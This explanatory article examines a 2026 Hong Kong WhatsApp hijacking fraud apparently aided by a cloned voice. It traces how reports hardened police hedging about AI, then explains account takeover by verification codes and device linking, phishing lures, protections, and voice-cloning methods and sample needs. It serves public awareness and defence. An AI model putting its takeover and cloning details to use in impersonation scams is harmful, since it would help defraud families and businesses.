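# The WhatsApp voice-note scam that took HK$10 million from a Hong Kong man in 2026

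## What happened to the victim and what the police disclosed

On 29 July 2026 the Hong Kong police disclosed a fraud that had cost one man more than HK$10 million (about US$1.27 million). Criminals had gained control of his father's WhatsApp account and used it to send him voice notes (recorded messages) asking for money. The voice sounded to him like his father's. News outlets in several countries later reported that artificial intelligence had produced the voice, but the police had written only that fraudsters in such cases "may" use AI.

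Account hijacking means taking control of someone's messaging account and writing to his contacts as him, which requires no artificial voice. FMLIT (2023), the Fraud and Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce of Hong Kong's police and banks, traced the practice to 2014, when hackers used a flaw in the messaging app LINE to get into users' accounts and talked their relatives and friends into buying prepaid cards. Scammers began doing much the same on WhatsApp in 2017. Voice cloning, which was used in the 2026 case according to the press, means generating new speech in a particular person's voice from recordings of that person. A hijacker could use it to reply when a relative doubts a text message and wants to hear a familiar voice.

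### The order of events

The fullest account of the case is *騎劫WhatsApp帳戶騙案｜男子遭假父親呃千萬元存款* (2026), which the Hong Kong daily Wen Wei Po (香港文匯報) put online on the afternoon of the disclosure. It follows a post by the police.

The fraudsters first took over the father's WhatsApp account, then used it to send the son a voice note saying that his father urgently needed HK$1 million (about US$127,000) to transfer to a friend. The son thought the voice and way of speaking were extremely like his father's. He believed the message and made the transfer.

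The fraudsters then contacted the son in the same way, claiming that the friend needed another HK$2 million, and he paid again. After that, they used various pretexts to have him send money to several different bank accounts. He complied each time until he told them that his savings account was empty, and they then stopped contacting him. He learned of the fraud only when the police contacted him.

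The two requests with a stated amount total HK$3 million, so more than HK$7 million, over two thirds of the loss, left his account under pretexts that the police did not describe. The first voice note, the focus of nearly every retelling, accounts for at most a tenth of the money. It is also unclear how much of the rest depended on the voice. The police said that the second request came "in the same way" as the first, which presumably means another voice note. They said only that the excuses for the later requests varied, so some of those requests may have been plain text in a chat that the son already trusted.

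In this account, nobody interrupted the payments. The son did not become suspicious, the father did not step in, and the fraudsters stopped asking for money when there was none left.

The police did not say when the transfers were made or how long they took. They counted the case among more than 150 WhatsApp hijackings reported to them in the two weeks before the post. It was therefore reported in the second half of July, though the transfers may have happened earlier.

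Wen Wei Po put the loss at "as much as" HK$10 million in its opening paragraph, then at "more than" HK$10 million two sentences later. The Hong Kong Commercial Daily (香港商報) gave the same two figures that evening in *警方接獲逾150宗「WhatsApp賬戶騎劫」騙案 有男子遭假父親騙走千萬元存款*. The round number later reported abroad was therefore in use from the first day. "More than" is the better reading because both papers use it for the sum of all the transfers. On that reading, US$1.27 million is the minimum loss.

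### The police post and its advice

The police published the case on the Facebook page of CyberDefender, their public information platform on online crime. The post had two parts, and most of the later confusion comes from treating them as one.

The police told the story in the first part. They reported only the son's impression of the voice, which he found extremely similar to his father's, and did not state how the fraudsters had made the recordings. They mentioned AI only in the second part, a reminder to the public, where they warned that fraudsters who hijack WhatsApp accounts may use it to forge the voice of someone close to the target. The Chinese phrase is 有機會, "have a chance to", which is an ordinary way of saying "may" in Hong Kong. Read strictly, the police were describing a type of crime and did not say whether AI was used in this case.

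The police used this case to introduce a warning about forged voices, which they probably would not have done if they had thought AI an unlikely explanation. They seem to have suspected that AI was used, or at least wanted readers to consider it, but they did not claim to have established it.

Four pieces of advice followed:

- Do not rely on a voice note alone, since a similar voice does not make a message genuine.
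- When anyone asks for a transfer, first telephone that person and check.
- Switch on two-factor authentication. FMLIT uses this as the current name for WhatsApp's two-step verification, a PIN that the app asks for in addition to the one-time code sent to a phone number.
- Look regularly at the list of linked devices (the other phones, computers and browsers connected to the account) and log out any that are unfamiliar.

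The post also directed readers to CyberDefender's page on account hijacking and to the app version of Scameter, the police tool for checking phone numbers, links and payment accounts against fraud reports.

Most of this advice was old, but the police added the warning about voice notes in 2026. CyberDefender's *給家長的信* (2023), a letter to parents about a wave of hijackings that the same platform sent out in October 2023, already recommended two-factor authentication, regular checks of linked devices and a direct call to any relative who asks for money by message. It described a woman who received a message from her 17-year-old daughter's WhatsApp account asking for HK$14,000 in tutoring fees. She paid, then found out that someone had broken into the account. The 2026 case differed in the use of a voice and the amount, but it also involved a family member's real account, a plausible expense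 and a transfer made before anyone called.

### How the story changed in the retelling

The first Chinese-language reports stayed close to the post. *香港有騙徒偽裝受害者父親發訊息詐騙千萬港元* (2026), which the Hong Kong China News Agency (香港中通社) sent out on the evening of 29 July, also gave the loss as "more than" HK$10 million and left the mention of AI in the closing reminder, still qualified by "may".

The South China Morning Post, Hong Kong's main English-language daily, covered the post on the same day, and most foreign outlets learned of it from that coverage. The headline began "Hong Kong raises alert on AI voices" and then mentioned the 150 hijackings and the HK$26 million lost in them. Both parts are accurate, but readers could take them together to mean that AI voices played a part in all 150 cases, which the police had not suggested. The article's opening sentence also gave the man's loss as HK$10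 million, without qualification.

Within a day, on 30 July, the South Korean daily Segye Ilbo reported that fraud using AI imitations of relatives' voices was rampant in Hong Kong (허, 2026, *아빠 목소리였는데"…홍콩서 가족 AI 음성 복제 사기 기승, 2주 만에 47억원 피해*). The article cites the South China Morning Post, and its headline attributes the entire two-week loss of 4.7 billion won to voice cloning. The police had described one case involving a voice that resembled a relative's and did not say how many of the other cases involved one.

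English-language technology sites reported the story in August. Alex Blake's TechRadar article, *WhatsApp scam costs Hong Kong man $1.27 million*, credits the police by way of the South China Morning Post, but states as fact that the scammers "used artificial intelligence (AI) on WhatsApp to impersonate his father". It also omits "more than" from the amount. The article advises readers to hang up and call back, and to agree on a codeword that would expose an impostor during a call, but the police had not described a call. The son received recordings, which he could have replayed before paying.

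From there the claim passed into catalogues of AI incidents. One is a deepfake database kept by Resemble AI, a company that sells voice-generation and detection software. Its entry, *Reported WhatsApp scam costs Hong Kong man $1.27 million*, is worded more cautiously than Blake's account, adding "reported" and "allegedly" to the headline and "reportedly" to the summary. But it relies on TechRadar, citing the police and the South China Morning Post only secondhand.

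The most careful of the later versions is AI Incident Database's *Incident 1648* (2026), part of a public catalogue of harms in which AI reportedly had a role. Its editor, Daniel Atherton, wrote of a "purported" AI-generated impersonation and described the messages themselves only as closely resembling the father's voice and speech. The rest of the entry needs more caution:

- The incident date, 29 July, is the day of the police post and not the day of the fraud.
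- WhatsApp appears among the "alleged implicated AI systems", although its part in the case was to carry the messages.
- The headline of the Hong Kong China News Agency report, in machine translation, turns one victim and his father into several "victims' fathers".
- The entry lists three reports, from the South China Morning Post, the Hong Kong agency and TechRadar. All three go back to the one Facebook post, so together they are no stronger as evidence than the post alone.

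By the end of August, Hong Kong coverage had also dropped the hedge. The Standard's *WhatsApp hijacking cases surge 154 to 2020*, an article on new police figures, reports that a businessman lost over HK$10 million to "a deepfake voice message imitating his father". It quotes a police superintendent, Rachel Hui Yee-wai, on scammers' use of deepfake technology in general, but gives no source for its claim about the businessman. The police may have reached a firmer view of the case by then, or the newspaper may have added the word "deepfake" itself.

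*New WhatsApp AI Voice Clone Scam Is Hitting Hard*, a post on the financial fraud blog Frank on Fraud, adds that the son made seven transfers to three local accounts through the Faster Payment System (FPS), Hong Kong's system for near-instant transfers between banks and e-wallets. It also describes him as a senior manager at his father's company. If he was, a request from his father to pay a business contact would have been an ordinary part of his work.

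These details are compatible with the police account of several bank accounts and repeated payments. But the blogger gave no source for them, and none of them appears in the Hong Kong reports of 29 July. The post is also careless in other places. It calls the voice "a perfect AI clone", though a few lines later it quotes the police as saying only "may". It repeatedly drops the "HK" from the sums, so a reader who took them for US dollars would think the loss was almost eight times as large. It also gives the victim two different surnames, though these could be the Cantonese and Mandarin spellings of a single Chinese character, and the blogger may have worked from a translated Chinese report with more detail than the police post. Until such a report turns up, the blog is the only source for the seven transfers, the three accounts and the job.

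### What is not public

The voice notes are the largest gap in the public account. Nobody has published them or said how many there were, how long they lasted or what they contained beyond the two requests. The police have not said whether an examiner has analysed the audio. Outsiders therefore have only the son's judgement that the voice was right, which he formed when he had no reason to doubt it.

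How the father lost his account is also unknown. On 31 August the police described how hijackings usually happen, without referring to his case. *Warning for WhatsApp users as hijacking scams jump* (2026), from Hong Kong's public broadcaster RTHK, quotes Chief Inspector Alvin Wong on text messages that lure users to a harmful link. It is not known whether the father clicked on such a link, when he noticed that strangers were using his account, whether he tried to warn anyone, or how long the fraudsters could read his chats before they wrote to his son.

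No arrest or recovery of the money has been reported. RTHK's report mentions victims who lost more than HK$10 million but gives no details of their cases. It may also be referring to victims other than this man, since The Standard describes a financial manager who lost HK$12.2 million after following instructions from his supervisor's hijacked account. By mid-October the police were using a newer case to warn the public. *WhatsApp帳戶騎劫 騙徒開設假工作群組 虛擬貨幣公司逾400萬港元被轉走* (2026), in the Chinese-language daily Sing Tao (星島日報), reports that a virtual-currency company lost over HK$4 million after fraudsters set up a fake work group and posed as a client.

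The police have also not explained what led them to the son. They contacted him before he knew he had been defrauded, so they must have learned of the fraud another way. A bank may have noticed the payments, the father may have reported his stolen account, or officers may have been following one of the receiving accounts in another case. Knowing which of these happened would show who could detect the fraud before the victim did, and how soon.

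## How a WhatsApp account is taken over

The police have not said how the fraudsters got into the father's account, but official warnings from Hong Kong and elsewhere describe two usual methods. In re-registration, the owner gives away a verification code and the hijackers use it to move the account to another phone. In device linking, the owner unknowingly links the hijackers' phone or computer to the account. Both normally begin with phishing, in which fake messages and websites trick people into handing over codes or access.

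Hijackers who re-register an account lock the owner out but do not get his old chats. If they link a device instead, they can read his chats while he continues to use the account.

### Re-registration with a verification code

A WhatsApp account is tied to a phone number. When someone enters that number in the app on a new phone, WhatsApp sends a verification code to the number and treats whoever types in the code as the owner. This lets people keep their accounts when they change phones. A hijacker can enter someone else's number, but the code goes to the owner, so the hijacker has to get it from them.

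In the older version, swindlers posed as friends or relatives and asked people to forward their codes, according to the city's privacy watchdog, as Hong Kong Free Press reported in October 2023. In a later version, described by FMLIT, a text message leads to a fake website where the victim enters his phone number and then the code that arrives. The message with the code does come from WhatsApp, so checking its sender does not help. FMLIT also recommends a strong voicemail password, because thieves can steal a code left there by a voice call.

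The owner can notice the takeover quickly because WhatsApp logs him out. The hijackers can write to people as him and receive his new messages. They cannot see his earlier conversations, according to *What to do if your WhatsApp account gets hacked*, a guide from the security company Kaspersky.

The owner can also get the account back. In *Protecting Yourself From WhatsApp Hijacking*, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore advises victims to log in again with their number and enter the new code they receive, which logs the scammer out. If the scammer has set up two-step verification, the owner may have to wait seven days. The scammer cannot use the account during that week either, according to guidance from the UK's Ministry of Justice. An owner who knows this can stop the scammer's messages within minutes, though he may then have to warn his family by phone.

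### Linking the hijackers' device

WhatsApp lets a user link up to four extra devices, either by scanning a QR code or by using his phone number and a one-time pairing code. Steffen Zahn took these details from WhatsApp's help pages for his 2026 article on the technology site Notebookcheck, *WhatsApp: the encryption protects a stranger's device too*. Each linked phone connects independently, according to WhatsApp's blog, so the hijackers do not need the owner's phone to be nearby or online.

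Hijackers need the account owner's approval to link a device, and they get it by disguising the request. A month before the police disclosed the father's case, HKCERT (2026), Hong Kong's computer emergency response centre, warned of phishing sites that closely resembled WhatsApp's. Victims either used WhatsApp to scan a QR code on the site or copied a "so called verification code" from the site into the app. Either action linked a stranger's device to their account.

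The advice never to share a verification code applies to re-registration, where the victim gives away a code sent to his phone. It does not fully cover device linking, because the fake site can give the victim a code to enter on his own phone, and he may believe that he has given nothing away.

The victim stays logged in, and his phone works as before. He also gets no failed sign-in alerts or password emails, according to *WhatsApp Scam Hijacks Accounts via Linked Devices Feature* (Mascellino, 2026), which reports on research by the security company Malwarebytes. In similar cases described in the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory Involving The Compromise Of Whatsapp Accounts* (2026), victims found out only when their contacts told them about unusual requests.

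Meanwhile the hijackers can read recent chats and new messages as they arrive, and write as the owner. By default, WhatsApp masks at least one kind of message on linked devices, the one-time passcodes that businesses send through it, according to *WhatsApp Business Platform*, the developer documentation from WhatsApp's parent company, Meta. WhatsApp also disconnects linked devices if the owner does not open the app on his main phone for 14 days. But most people open it far more often, as Zahn points out, which keeps the hijackers' device connected too.

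The owner might still notice the hijackers' messages, since a message sent from a linked device normally also appears on the main phone. HKCERT's *Phishing Alert* advises users to check the app's archived folder for malicious records, presumably because hijackers have hidden chats there. If the fraudsters linked a device to the father's account, the voice notes and his son's replies may have been on the father's phone while the son was paying, unless the fraudsters hid or deleted them.

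End-to-end encryption does not prevent either kind of takeover. It stops outsiders, including WhatsApp itself, from reading messages as they travel between the devices in a chat. Hijackers don't need to break the encryption because their own device receives the messages in readable form, either as a device linked to the account or, after re-registration, as the replacement for the owner's phone.

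Accounts can also be taken over through malicious software or when people forget to log out of WhatsApp on a public computer, according to FMLIT. HKCERT adds that attackers may exploit known flaws in old versions of WhatsApp and of the iPhone's operating system without the owner doing anything. The father may therefore have made no mistake beyond putting off an update, although the Hong Kong police describe phishing as the usual cause.

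### How victims are drawn in

The most common lure described in the Hong Kong warnings is a message saying that WhatsApp is about to suspend the account, or has locked it for security reasons, and that the owner must follow a link to keep or restore it. The link leads to a fake service page, in some cases called a "WhatsApp Security Centre". People who have been told their account is at risk expect to have to prove who they are, so a request for a code seems natural.

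Chief Inspector Alvin Wong told RTHK on 31 August 2026 that the scammers had no new technology and "use the same technology by sending the phishing SMS". He was describing how they use these messages to get into accounts. His remark is not evidence against a cloned voice in the father's case, because the voice notes came after the takeover.

Wong's description also matches what the police said in 2024. Another chief inspector, Leung Yee-tak, called the methods "actually nothing new" in the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong police sound alarm over resurgence in fraudsters hijacking WhatsApp accounts*. At the time, scammers were posing as WhatsApp customer service and sending people to fake websites, where the victims entered a phone number and a code.

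HKCERT counted 1,435 reports of phishing that impersonated WhatsApp in the first half of 2026, according to IntelFusions' *Chat app scams now outnumber bank scams in Hong Kong* (2026), a summary on a security news site. That was 27 per cent of all 5,305 phishing cases and far more than the 557 for Telegram, the next most impersonated platform. Social media and messaging services accounted for 46 per cent of the cases, and banks and other financial and payment services for 17 per cent. Because these figures count phishing reports rather than stolen accounts, they may include reports from people who recognised a fake page and kept their accounts.

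Police Superintendent Rachel Hui told the South China Morning Post in 2026 that phishing links used to target credit card details, but that in recent years criminals have increasingly used them to take over accounts, including WhatsApp accounts.

Other lures come from the accounts of people the victim knows. In the Singapore cases, a contact asked the victim to vote for a friend's child in a dance competition and to "verify" the vote with a code or QR code. The contact's account had often been hijacked in the same way. In August 2026, Malwarebytes found versions involving a ballet performance, a dog competition and a school event. Researchers had documented the technique in December 2025 under the name GhostPairing, in cases that used fake photo pages instead of a vote. Hijackers can use each stolen account to message its owner's friends, so the father may have received his lure from the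 account of someone he trusted.

In search-result poisoning, scammers don't need to send the victim a message. They build a fake WhatsApp login page and get it to the top of search results by buying advertisements or manipulating the ranking. Someone who wants to use WhatsApp on a computer searches for it, clicks the first result and scans its QR code, as he would on the real site. FMLIT traced this method in Hong Kong to the months after August 2023, and the police still mentioned it in August 2026.

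An account takeover can also hurt someone who never saw the fake page, as a case in slides by the police's Anti-Deception Coordination Centre shows. The finance manager of a cryptocurrency-mining machine manufacturer logged in to WhatsApp through a phishing site recommended by Baidu, the Chinese search engine, and hijackers took over the account. A buyer had agreed to pay the manufacturer in six instalments. Messages from the manager's account told him to send the money to a new wallet address and pressed him for the third instalment.

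This lure also avoids the suspicion that an unexpected request might raise. Malwarebytes tells users never to scan a QR code or enter a linking code for something they did not start themselves, but a person who searches for the login page has started the login himself. He has to notice that the web address is wrong. FMLIT's suggestion to bookmark frequently used sites is more practical because it removes the need to search.

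### What the hijackers can use

A hijacked account gives fraudsters contacts to message and a name those contacts trust. Hong Kong Free Press reported that over a few weeks in 2023, hijackings at five social welfare groups and schools in Hong Kong exposed the personal data of 900 people, including the names and mobile numbers of students and their parents. A family's chats may also show who is related to whom, who handles money and who is travelling.

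Old messages show what the owner calls his son, how long his messages are and whether he usually types or records. Hui said scammers study chat histories to copy a person's style, according to The Standard. If the owner has sent voice notes, the chats may also contain recordings that fraudsters could resend or use to clone his voice.

Work chats contain details of payments. The hijackers in the mining case apparently knew that an instalment was due, so they only had to change where it went. The virtual-currency company whose loss Sing Tao reported in October 2026 was vulnerable to a more elaborate version of this fraud. *Шахраї викрали в працівника криптокомпанії понад $500 000 через фальшиву групу WhatsApp* (2026), on the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA, reports that hijackers got into an employee's account, blocked his real work group and its members, and then built a copy with the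 same name, pictures and list of participants.

In the copied group, one of the hijackers posed as a client and made a routine request to exchange cryptocurrency. The employee followed the company's normal procedure of sending the cryptocurrency first and charging the client's account afterwards. He became suspicious only when the account held too little money, and he phoned the client. He then found an unknown device linked to his WhatsApp account. The hijackers had been able to watch him through it for some time, and they used his own account to deceive him.

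Most of this material is in old chats, which hijackers can read after linking a device but not after re-registering the account. The Standard quotes Hui on the study of chat histories, which suggests device linking, but it also describes victims entering their phone number and "verification codes", which sounds like re-registration. The newspaper may have used "verification codes" for pairing codes as well, as the fake pages do.

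The distinction gives some reason to think that the fraudsters linked a device to the father's account. The son recognised his father's way of speaking, which they could have learned from old voice notes. No warning from the father reached his son during several transfers, which is easier to explain if the father was still logged in and noticed nothing. Neither point is strong. The fraudsters could have found recordings elsewhere, and a request for money for a friend takes little research. The father may also have been locked out without realising that anyone was writing to his son, or the son may have made all the transfers within a few hours. If the fraudsters re-registered the account, however, any recordings of the father's voice must have come from somewhere other than his old chats.

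### What each protection stops

Police advise users to switch on two-factor authentication and to check their linked devices, and each step deals with a different way of taking over an account.

| Protection | Against re-registration | Against device linking |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step verification | Blocks it, unless the owner gives away the PIN or password too | Does not stop it |
| Passkey | Uncertain, since a texted code may still work | Does not stop it |
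| Checking linked devices | Of no use while the owner is locked out | Ends it, but only after the hijackers have had access |
| Meta's linking warning | Does not apply | Can stop it if Meta flags the request and the owner cancels |

According to FMLIT, two-step verification gradually made hijacking harder after the first wave of WhatsApp cases in 2017. It used a six-digit PIN at the time of the father's case. On 25 August 2026 WhatsApp replaced the PIN with a password that can include letters and special characters, as Meta (2026) announced in *New Account Security Features for WhatsApp*.

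A longer password is harder to guess, but a victim can still give it away. In February 2026 two German security agencies, the BfV and the BSI, warned in *Phishing über Messengerdienste* about fake support accounts that asked people for their PIN, mainly on the messaging app Signal. According to heise online's *Attack via Signal*, the agencies said similar methods would work on WhatsApp. A person who believes he is unlocking his account may type in both the code and the PIN.

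WhatsApp asks for the two-step verification PIN or password when someone registers an account, but not when they link a device. HKCERT and the Singapore police recommend two-step verification in their warnings about device linking. This is good advice because it protects against re-registration, but readers could easily conclude that it would also have kept the stranger's device out, which it would not.

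Passkeys let a user log back in with a fingerprint, his face or the phone's screen lock. More than a billion people have set one up, according to Meta. A passkey is safer than a texted code because nobody can read it out to a caller or type it into a fake page. But Meta presents it in its announcement as another way to log in, and does not say that WhatsApp stops accepting texted codes for accounts that have a passkey. If WhatsApp still accepts them, hijackers can ignore the passkey and ask for the code. Zahn notes that a passkey also does not prevent device linking, because the owner confirms the request himself.

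The list of linked devices is the surest way to discover a stranger's device, and the owner can log it out with a tap. But few people check the list every day, and hijackers need only a few hours to ask a relative for money. Zahn also found that the list shows when a device was last active but not when someone linked it, so the owner cannot tell how long a stranger has been reading his chats. After re-registration, he has to recover the account before he can open the list. The Ministry of Justice tells people to check it then for unknown devices.

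*Meta Launches New Anti-Scam Tools* (Meta, 2026) announced in March 2026 that WhatsApp would warn users when "behavioral signals" made a request to link a new device look suspicious. The warning gives the device's rough location and says that it could read recent chats and send messages, according to *WhatsApp protects users from a common device-linking scam* by WABetaInfo, a site that tracks changes to the app. The user can then cancel or continue.

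This warning is probably the most useful technical protection against device linking, because it tells the victim what he is really approving before any harm is done. But Meta does not flag every request and has not said what makes one suspicious. WABetaInfo thinks that a location different from the owner's is probably one of the signals, in which case hijackers in the same city might attract less attention. A victim who expects to lose his account may also continue despite the warning. It is not known whether the father saw such a warning.

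According to Philip Chua, Meta's Asia-Pacific policy director for products, AI is also helping the company block suspicious device linking, but RTHK's report of his comments gives no figures. Hong Kong police received more than 150 reports of WhatsApp hijacking in two weeks of October 2026, about as many as in the two weeks before they disclosed the father's case. Many hijackers were therefore still succeeding, though Meta may have stopped many others, and the police did not say how many of these victims had linked a device.

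Two other features would have done little for the father. In January, Meta's *WhatsApp Strict Account Settings* (2026) introduced an optional lockdown mode for journalists, public figures and others who may face rare and sophisticated attacks. SecurityBrief Asia reported that it switches on two-step verification and blocks attachments from unknown senders. Few people have reason to use it. Scam Alert, an optional feature that looks for likely scam messages on the user's own phone, came too late. Meta (2026) only previewed it on 12 August, two weeks after the police disclosure.

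Scam Alert would also miss many of the lures, because it checks messages in WhatsApp and Wong described phishing by SMS. The police slides show that 90.9 per cent of Hong Kong's phishing fraud cases in 2025 began with a text message.

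## How a voice is copied from recordings

A voice-cloning system needs the text of the new message and a recording, called the sample, of the person it will imitate. Current systems need only a few seconds of speech. Researchers call the method zero-shot text-to-speech because it requires no extra training on the voice. If the fraudsters linked a device to the father's account, any voice notes in his chats could have served as the sample.

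### From a sample to new speech

The software first turns the voice sample into numbers. A model uses those numbers and the text to be spoken to generate new speech in numerical form, which a decoder then converts into a sound wave.

One of two common ways to turn a sample into numbers is a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice but not the words. A separate network, trained to tell speakers apart, produces the list. Two recordings of the same person should give similar lists even if he says different things. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a small cloning model that uses a list of 192 numbers.

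The other way uses audio tokens, which are codes for short slices of sound. A neural codec, a network that compresses audio, replaces each slice with a few codes from fixed lists, much as a paint chart replaces a colour with a number. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced Microsoft's VALL-E, which uses 75 slices per second and eight codes per slice. A three-second sample therefore shrinks from 72,000 numbers to 1,800 codes. The first code in each slice captures the broad character of the sound, and the other seven add detail.

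VALL-E then generates speech much as a chatbot generates text, by repeatedly predicting the next token. It receives the sample's tokens, a transcript of the sample and the new text, and continues the sequence. For the first code in each slice, the probability of a whole utterance is

$$p(c_1,\dots,c_T \mid x, s) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(c_t \mid c_1,\dots,c_{t-1},\, x,\, s)$$

where $x$ is the text, $s$ is the sample's tokens and $c_t$ is the token for slice $t$. Each new token depends on the text, the sample and everything generated so far. Because the sequence begins in one person's voice, the likeliest continuation is in that voice too. A second model fills in the other seven codes, and the codec's decoder turns them all into sound.

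Many newer systems divide the work differently. In the one that Xiang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, describe, a language model plans the speech at 12.5 tokens per second. A flow-matching model then produces a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment. It starts from random noise and improves it in small steps:

$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + v(x_t, t)\,\Delta t$$

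Here $x_t$ is the unfinished spectrogram and $v$ is the direction in which the model has learned to change it, given the planned speech, the sample and the speaker embedding. A vocoder turns the finished spectrogram into a sound wave.

Audio tokens preserve more of the sample than an embedding does, including its rhythm and the sound of the room. This can make a clone more convincing, but it can also carry over noise.

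### Voice conversion

Voice conversion starts from speech instead of text. An impostor records the message himself, and the software replaces his voice with the target's while keeping his words and much of his delivery. A native speaker can give the message natural pauses and emphasis, but he has to imitate the target's manner of speaking. If the fraudsters used conversion, one of them may have studied how the father talked, since the son recognised his father's way of speaking as well as his voice.

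*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) compares several converters. One worked very well with voices from its training data, and speech-recognition software recognised its output more easily than the original clips. But when it had only a short sample of a new voice, its clips were about 3.3 times as long as they should have been. The problem was timing rather than timbre, the quality that makes a voice recognisable. This was the worst result in the comparison, so it is weak evidence about converters in general.

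### How researchers measure a clone

Researchers usually check whether a cloned voice sounds like the right person and says the right words. *Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025) defines the standard measure for each.

Speaker similarity compares the speaker embeddings of the sample and the clone. It is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

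Suppose embeddings had only three numbers, and the sample gave $a = (1, 2, 2)$ and the clone $b = (2, 1, 2)$. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Each vector has length 3, so the similarity is 8/(3 × 3), or about 0.89. A recording of someone else might give $(2, -2, 1)$. Its sum with the sample is 2 − 4 + 2 = 0, so the similarity is 0. The maximum is 1, though some papers multiply the score by 100.

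For the word error rate, speech-recognition software transcribes the clone, and researchers count the differences from the intended text:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{\text{substitutions} + \text{deletions} + \text{insertions}}{\text{words in the intended text}}$$

If the text is "I left my keys on the kitchen table" and the transcript reads "I left keys on the kitchen tables", one word is missing and one is wrong. That makes two errors in eight words, or 25 per cent. For Chinese, researchers usually count characters instead of words.

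Neither number means much alone. Two real recordings of one person never score 1, and the software also makes mistakes with real speech. The similarity score also depends on which network produces the embeddings. *No-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026) compared how well cloning systems copied two groups of voices. For one system, the first group's clones scored significantly closer to the originals with one network, the second group's scored closer with another, and a third network showed no significant difference. Comparing a clone with real speech in the same test is therefore safer than comparing it with a clone from another paper.

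| System and test | Similarity, real speech | Similarity, clone | Error rate, real speech | Error rate, clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALL-E (2023), English | 0.754 | 0.580 | 2.2% | 5.9% |
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS (2026), Chinese | 0.755 | 0.792 | 1.26% | 0.84% |
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS (2026), English | 0.734 | 0.762 | 2.14% | 1.54% |
| ZONOS3-Mini (2026), average of 55 test sets | 0.738 | 0.812 | 9.49% | 6.71% |

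### From VALL-E to current systems

Microsoft's VALL-E popularized the claim that three seconds of recorded speech is enough to copy a voice. This was true in 2023, but the copies were imperfect. Microsoft trained VALL-E on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks read by some 7,000 people. Its copies scored 0.580 for similarity to the original speaker, compared with 0.754 for real recordings and 0.337 for an earlier system in the same test. VALL-E also slurred, skipped or repeated some words.

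By 2025 the best systems had caught up with real speech on these measures. *MiniMax-Speech* (2025) reports similarity comparable to that of real recordings and fewer recognition errors. Error rates have continued to fall in more recent papers. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026) reports an average error rate of 2.51 per cent on a common Chinese and English test that includes deliberately difficult sentences, compared with 2.95 per cent for the next best system.

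A clone can score higher for similarity than a real recording because it copies one sample, while a person sounds slightly different each time he speaks. Clones from an early version of ZONOS3-Mini scored 58.0 out of 100 for similarity to the sample, but only 52.2 for similarity to another recording of the same speaker.

Developers can also train a model to do well on the measures. Clark and colleagues refined their model with the same recognition and similarity software that they later used to grade it. That training explains only a little of the result, since the model scored 79.8 for similarity before it and 81.2 after. The clones outscored real speech with clean recordings, but with recordings made in everyday conditions, they scored 77.3 and real speech scored 79.3.

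Xiang and colleagues found that reducing already low error rates made speech less natural and expressive. A cloned voice that is easier to transcribe than a human one may be pronouncing its words too carefully.

### Cantonese

The father's voice notes were presumably in Cantonese, the main language of Hong Kong. Cantonese has a complex tone system, its spoken and literary forms differ, and its speakers often mix in English words. It also had little public training data until recently. *WenetSpeech-Yue* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) released 21,800 hours of Cantonese speech in September 2025, about 12,000 of them clean enough for training speech generators. The largest earlier public collection it lists had 203 hours.

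They used the new data to train two existing models further:

| Model | Error rate | Similarity | Accent rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llasa-1B, before | 53.31% | 0.732 | 2.32 |
| Llasa-1B, after | 10.89% | 0.762 | 4.34 |
| CosyVoice2, before | 14.38% | 0.812 | 3.22 |
| CosyVoice2, after | 10.33% | 0.821 | 4.21 |

Ten native speakers rated the accent. Before the extra training, Llasa-1B had been trained only on Mandarin and English. It could copy a Cantonese speaker's timbre fairly well, but its pronunciation was poor. The extra training greatly improved the accent but only slightly increased the similarity to the speaker's voice. A fraudster using a model without Cantonese training would have produced something like the father's voice with a foreign accent, which his son would probably have noticed.

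The listeners also thought the retrained Llasa-1B sounded more like the original speakers than CosyVoice2 did, although CosyVoice2 had the higher similarity score. Li and colleagues suggest this was because Llasa-1B's rhythm and style were more natural. The gap was small and the panel had only ten listeners, but the result fits the son's description, in which both the voice and the way of speaking mattered.

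By the summer of 2026 several systems could copy Cantonese voices closely. Shen, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared six of them in *FireRedTTS3* and found Cantonese similarity scores from 67.0 to 84.7 out of 100. Their own system scored 83.9 in Cantonese, 84.2 in Mandarin and 86.8 in English.

The Cantonese error rates in the same comparison were high, at 31 to 52 per cent, which Shen and colleagues attribute mainly to the recognition software. The same software had error rates of 13 to 27 per cent on real Cantonese speech in Li and colleagues' benchmark, which supports that explanation. The error rates are therefore weak evidence about whether a Hong Kong listener would understand the clones.

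Xiang and colleagues had native speakers judge their system in 20 Chinese dialects. The judges found the dialect perfectly authentic in two thirds of the clips and slightly off in most of the rest. The published figures combine all 20 dialects, so a weakness in any one would not show.

### What affects the quality of a clone

Jin, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested 18 openly available models in *RVCBench*. Quality improved quickly as the voice sample grew to about 8 to 12 seconds, and much more slowly after that. Some systems continue to benefit from longer samples. In *RSE-TTS* (2026), similarity rose from 0.378 with 3 seconds of speech to 0.518 with 12 and 0.569 with 24. Too long a sample can make the results worse, as with the Turkish system in *Alania-2* (2026), which worked best with 20 to 30 seconds but produced mostly wrong characters with two minutes.

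Copying someone's way of speaking takes more recorded speech than copying their timbre. *Long-Prompt Zero-Shot TTS* (2026) describes a system built for samples from 30 seconds to 30 minutes long. Longer samples hardly changed the copy's timbre but generally brought its pace, emphasis and intonation closer to the speaker's, with the best results at around ten minutes. The fraudsters could therefore have copied the father's timbre from one ordinary voice note. They might have needed many more to copy his way of speaking as well, or they may have relied on short messages that gave his son little chance to notice a difference.

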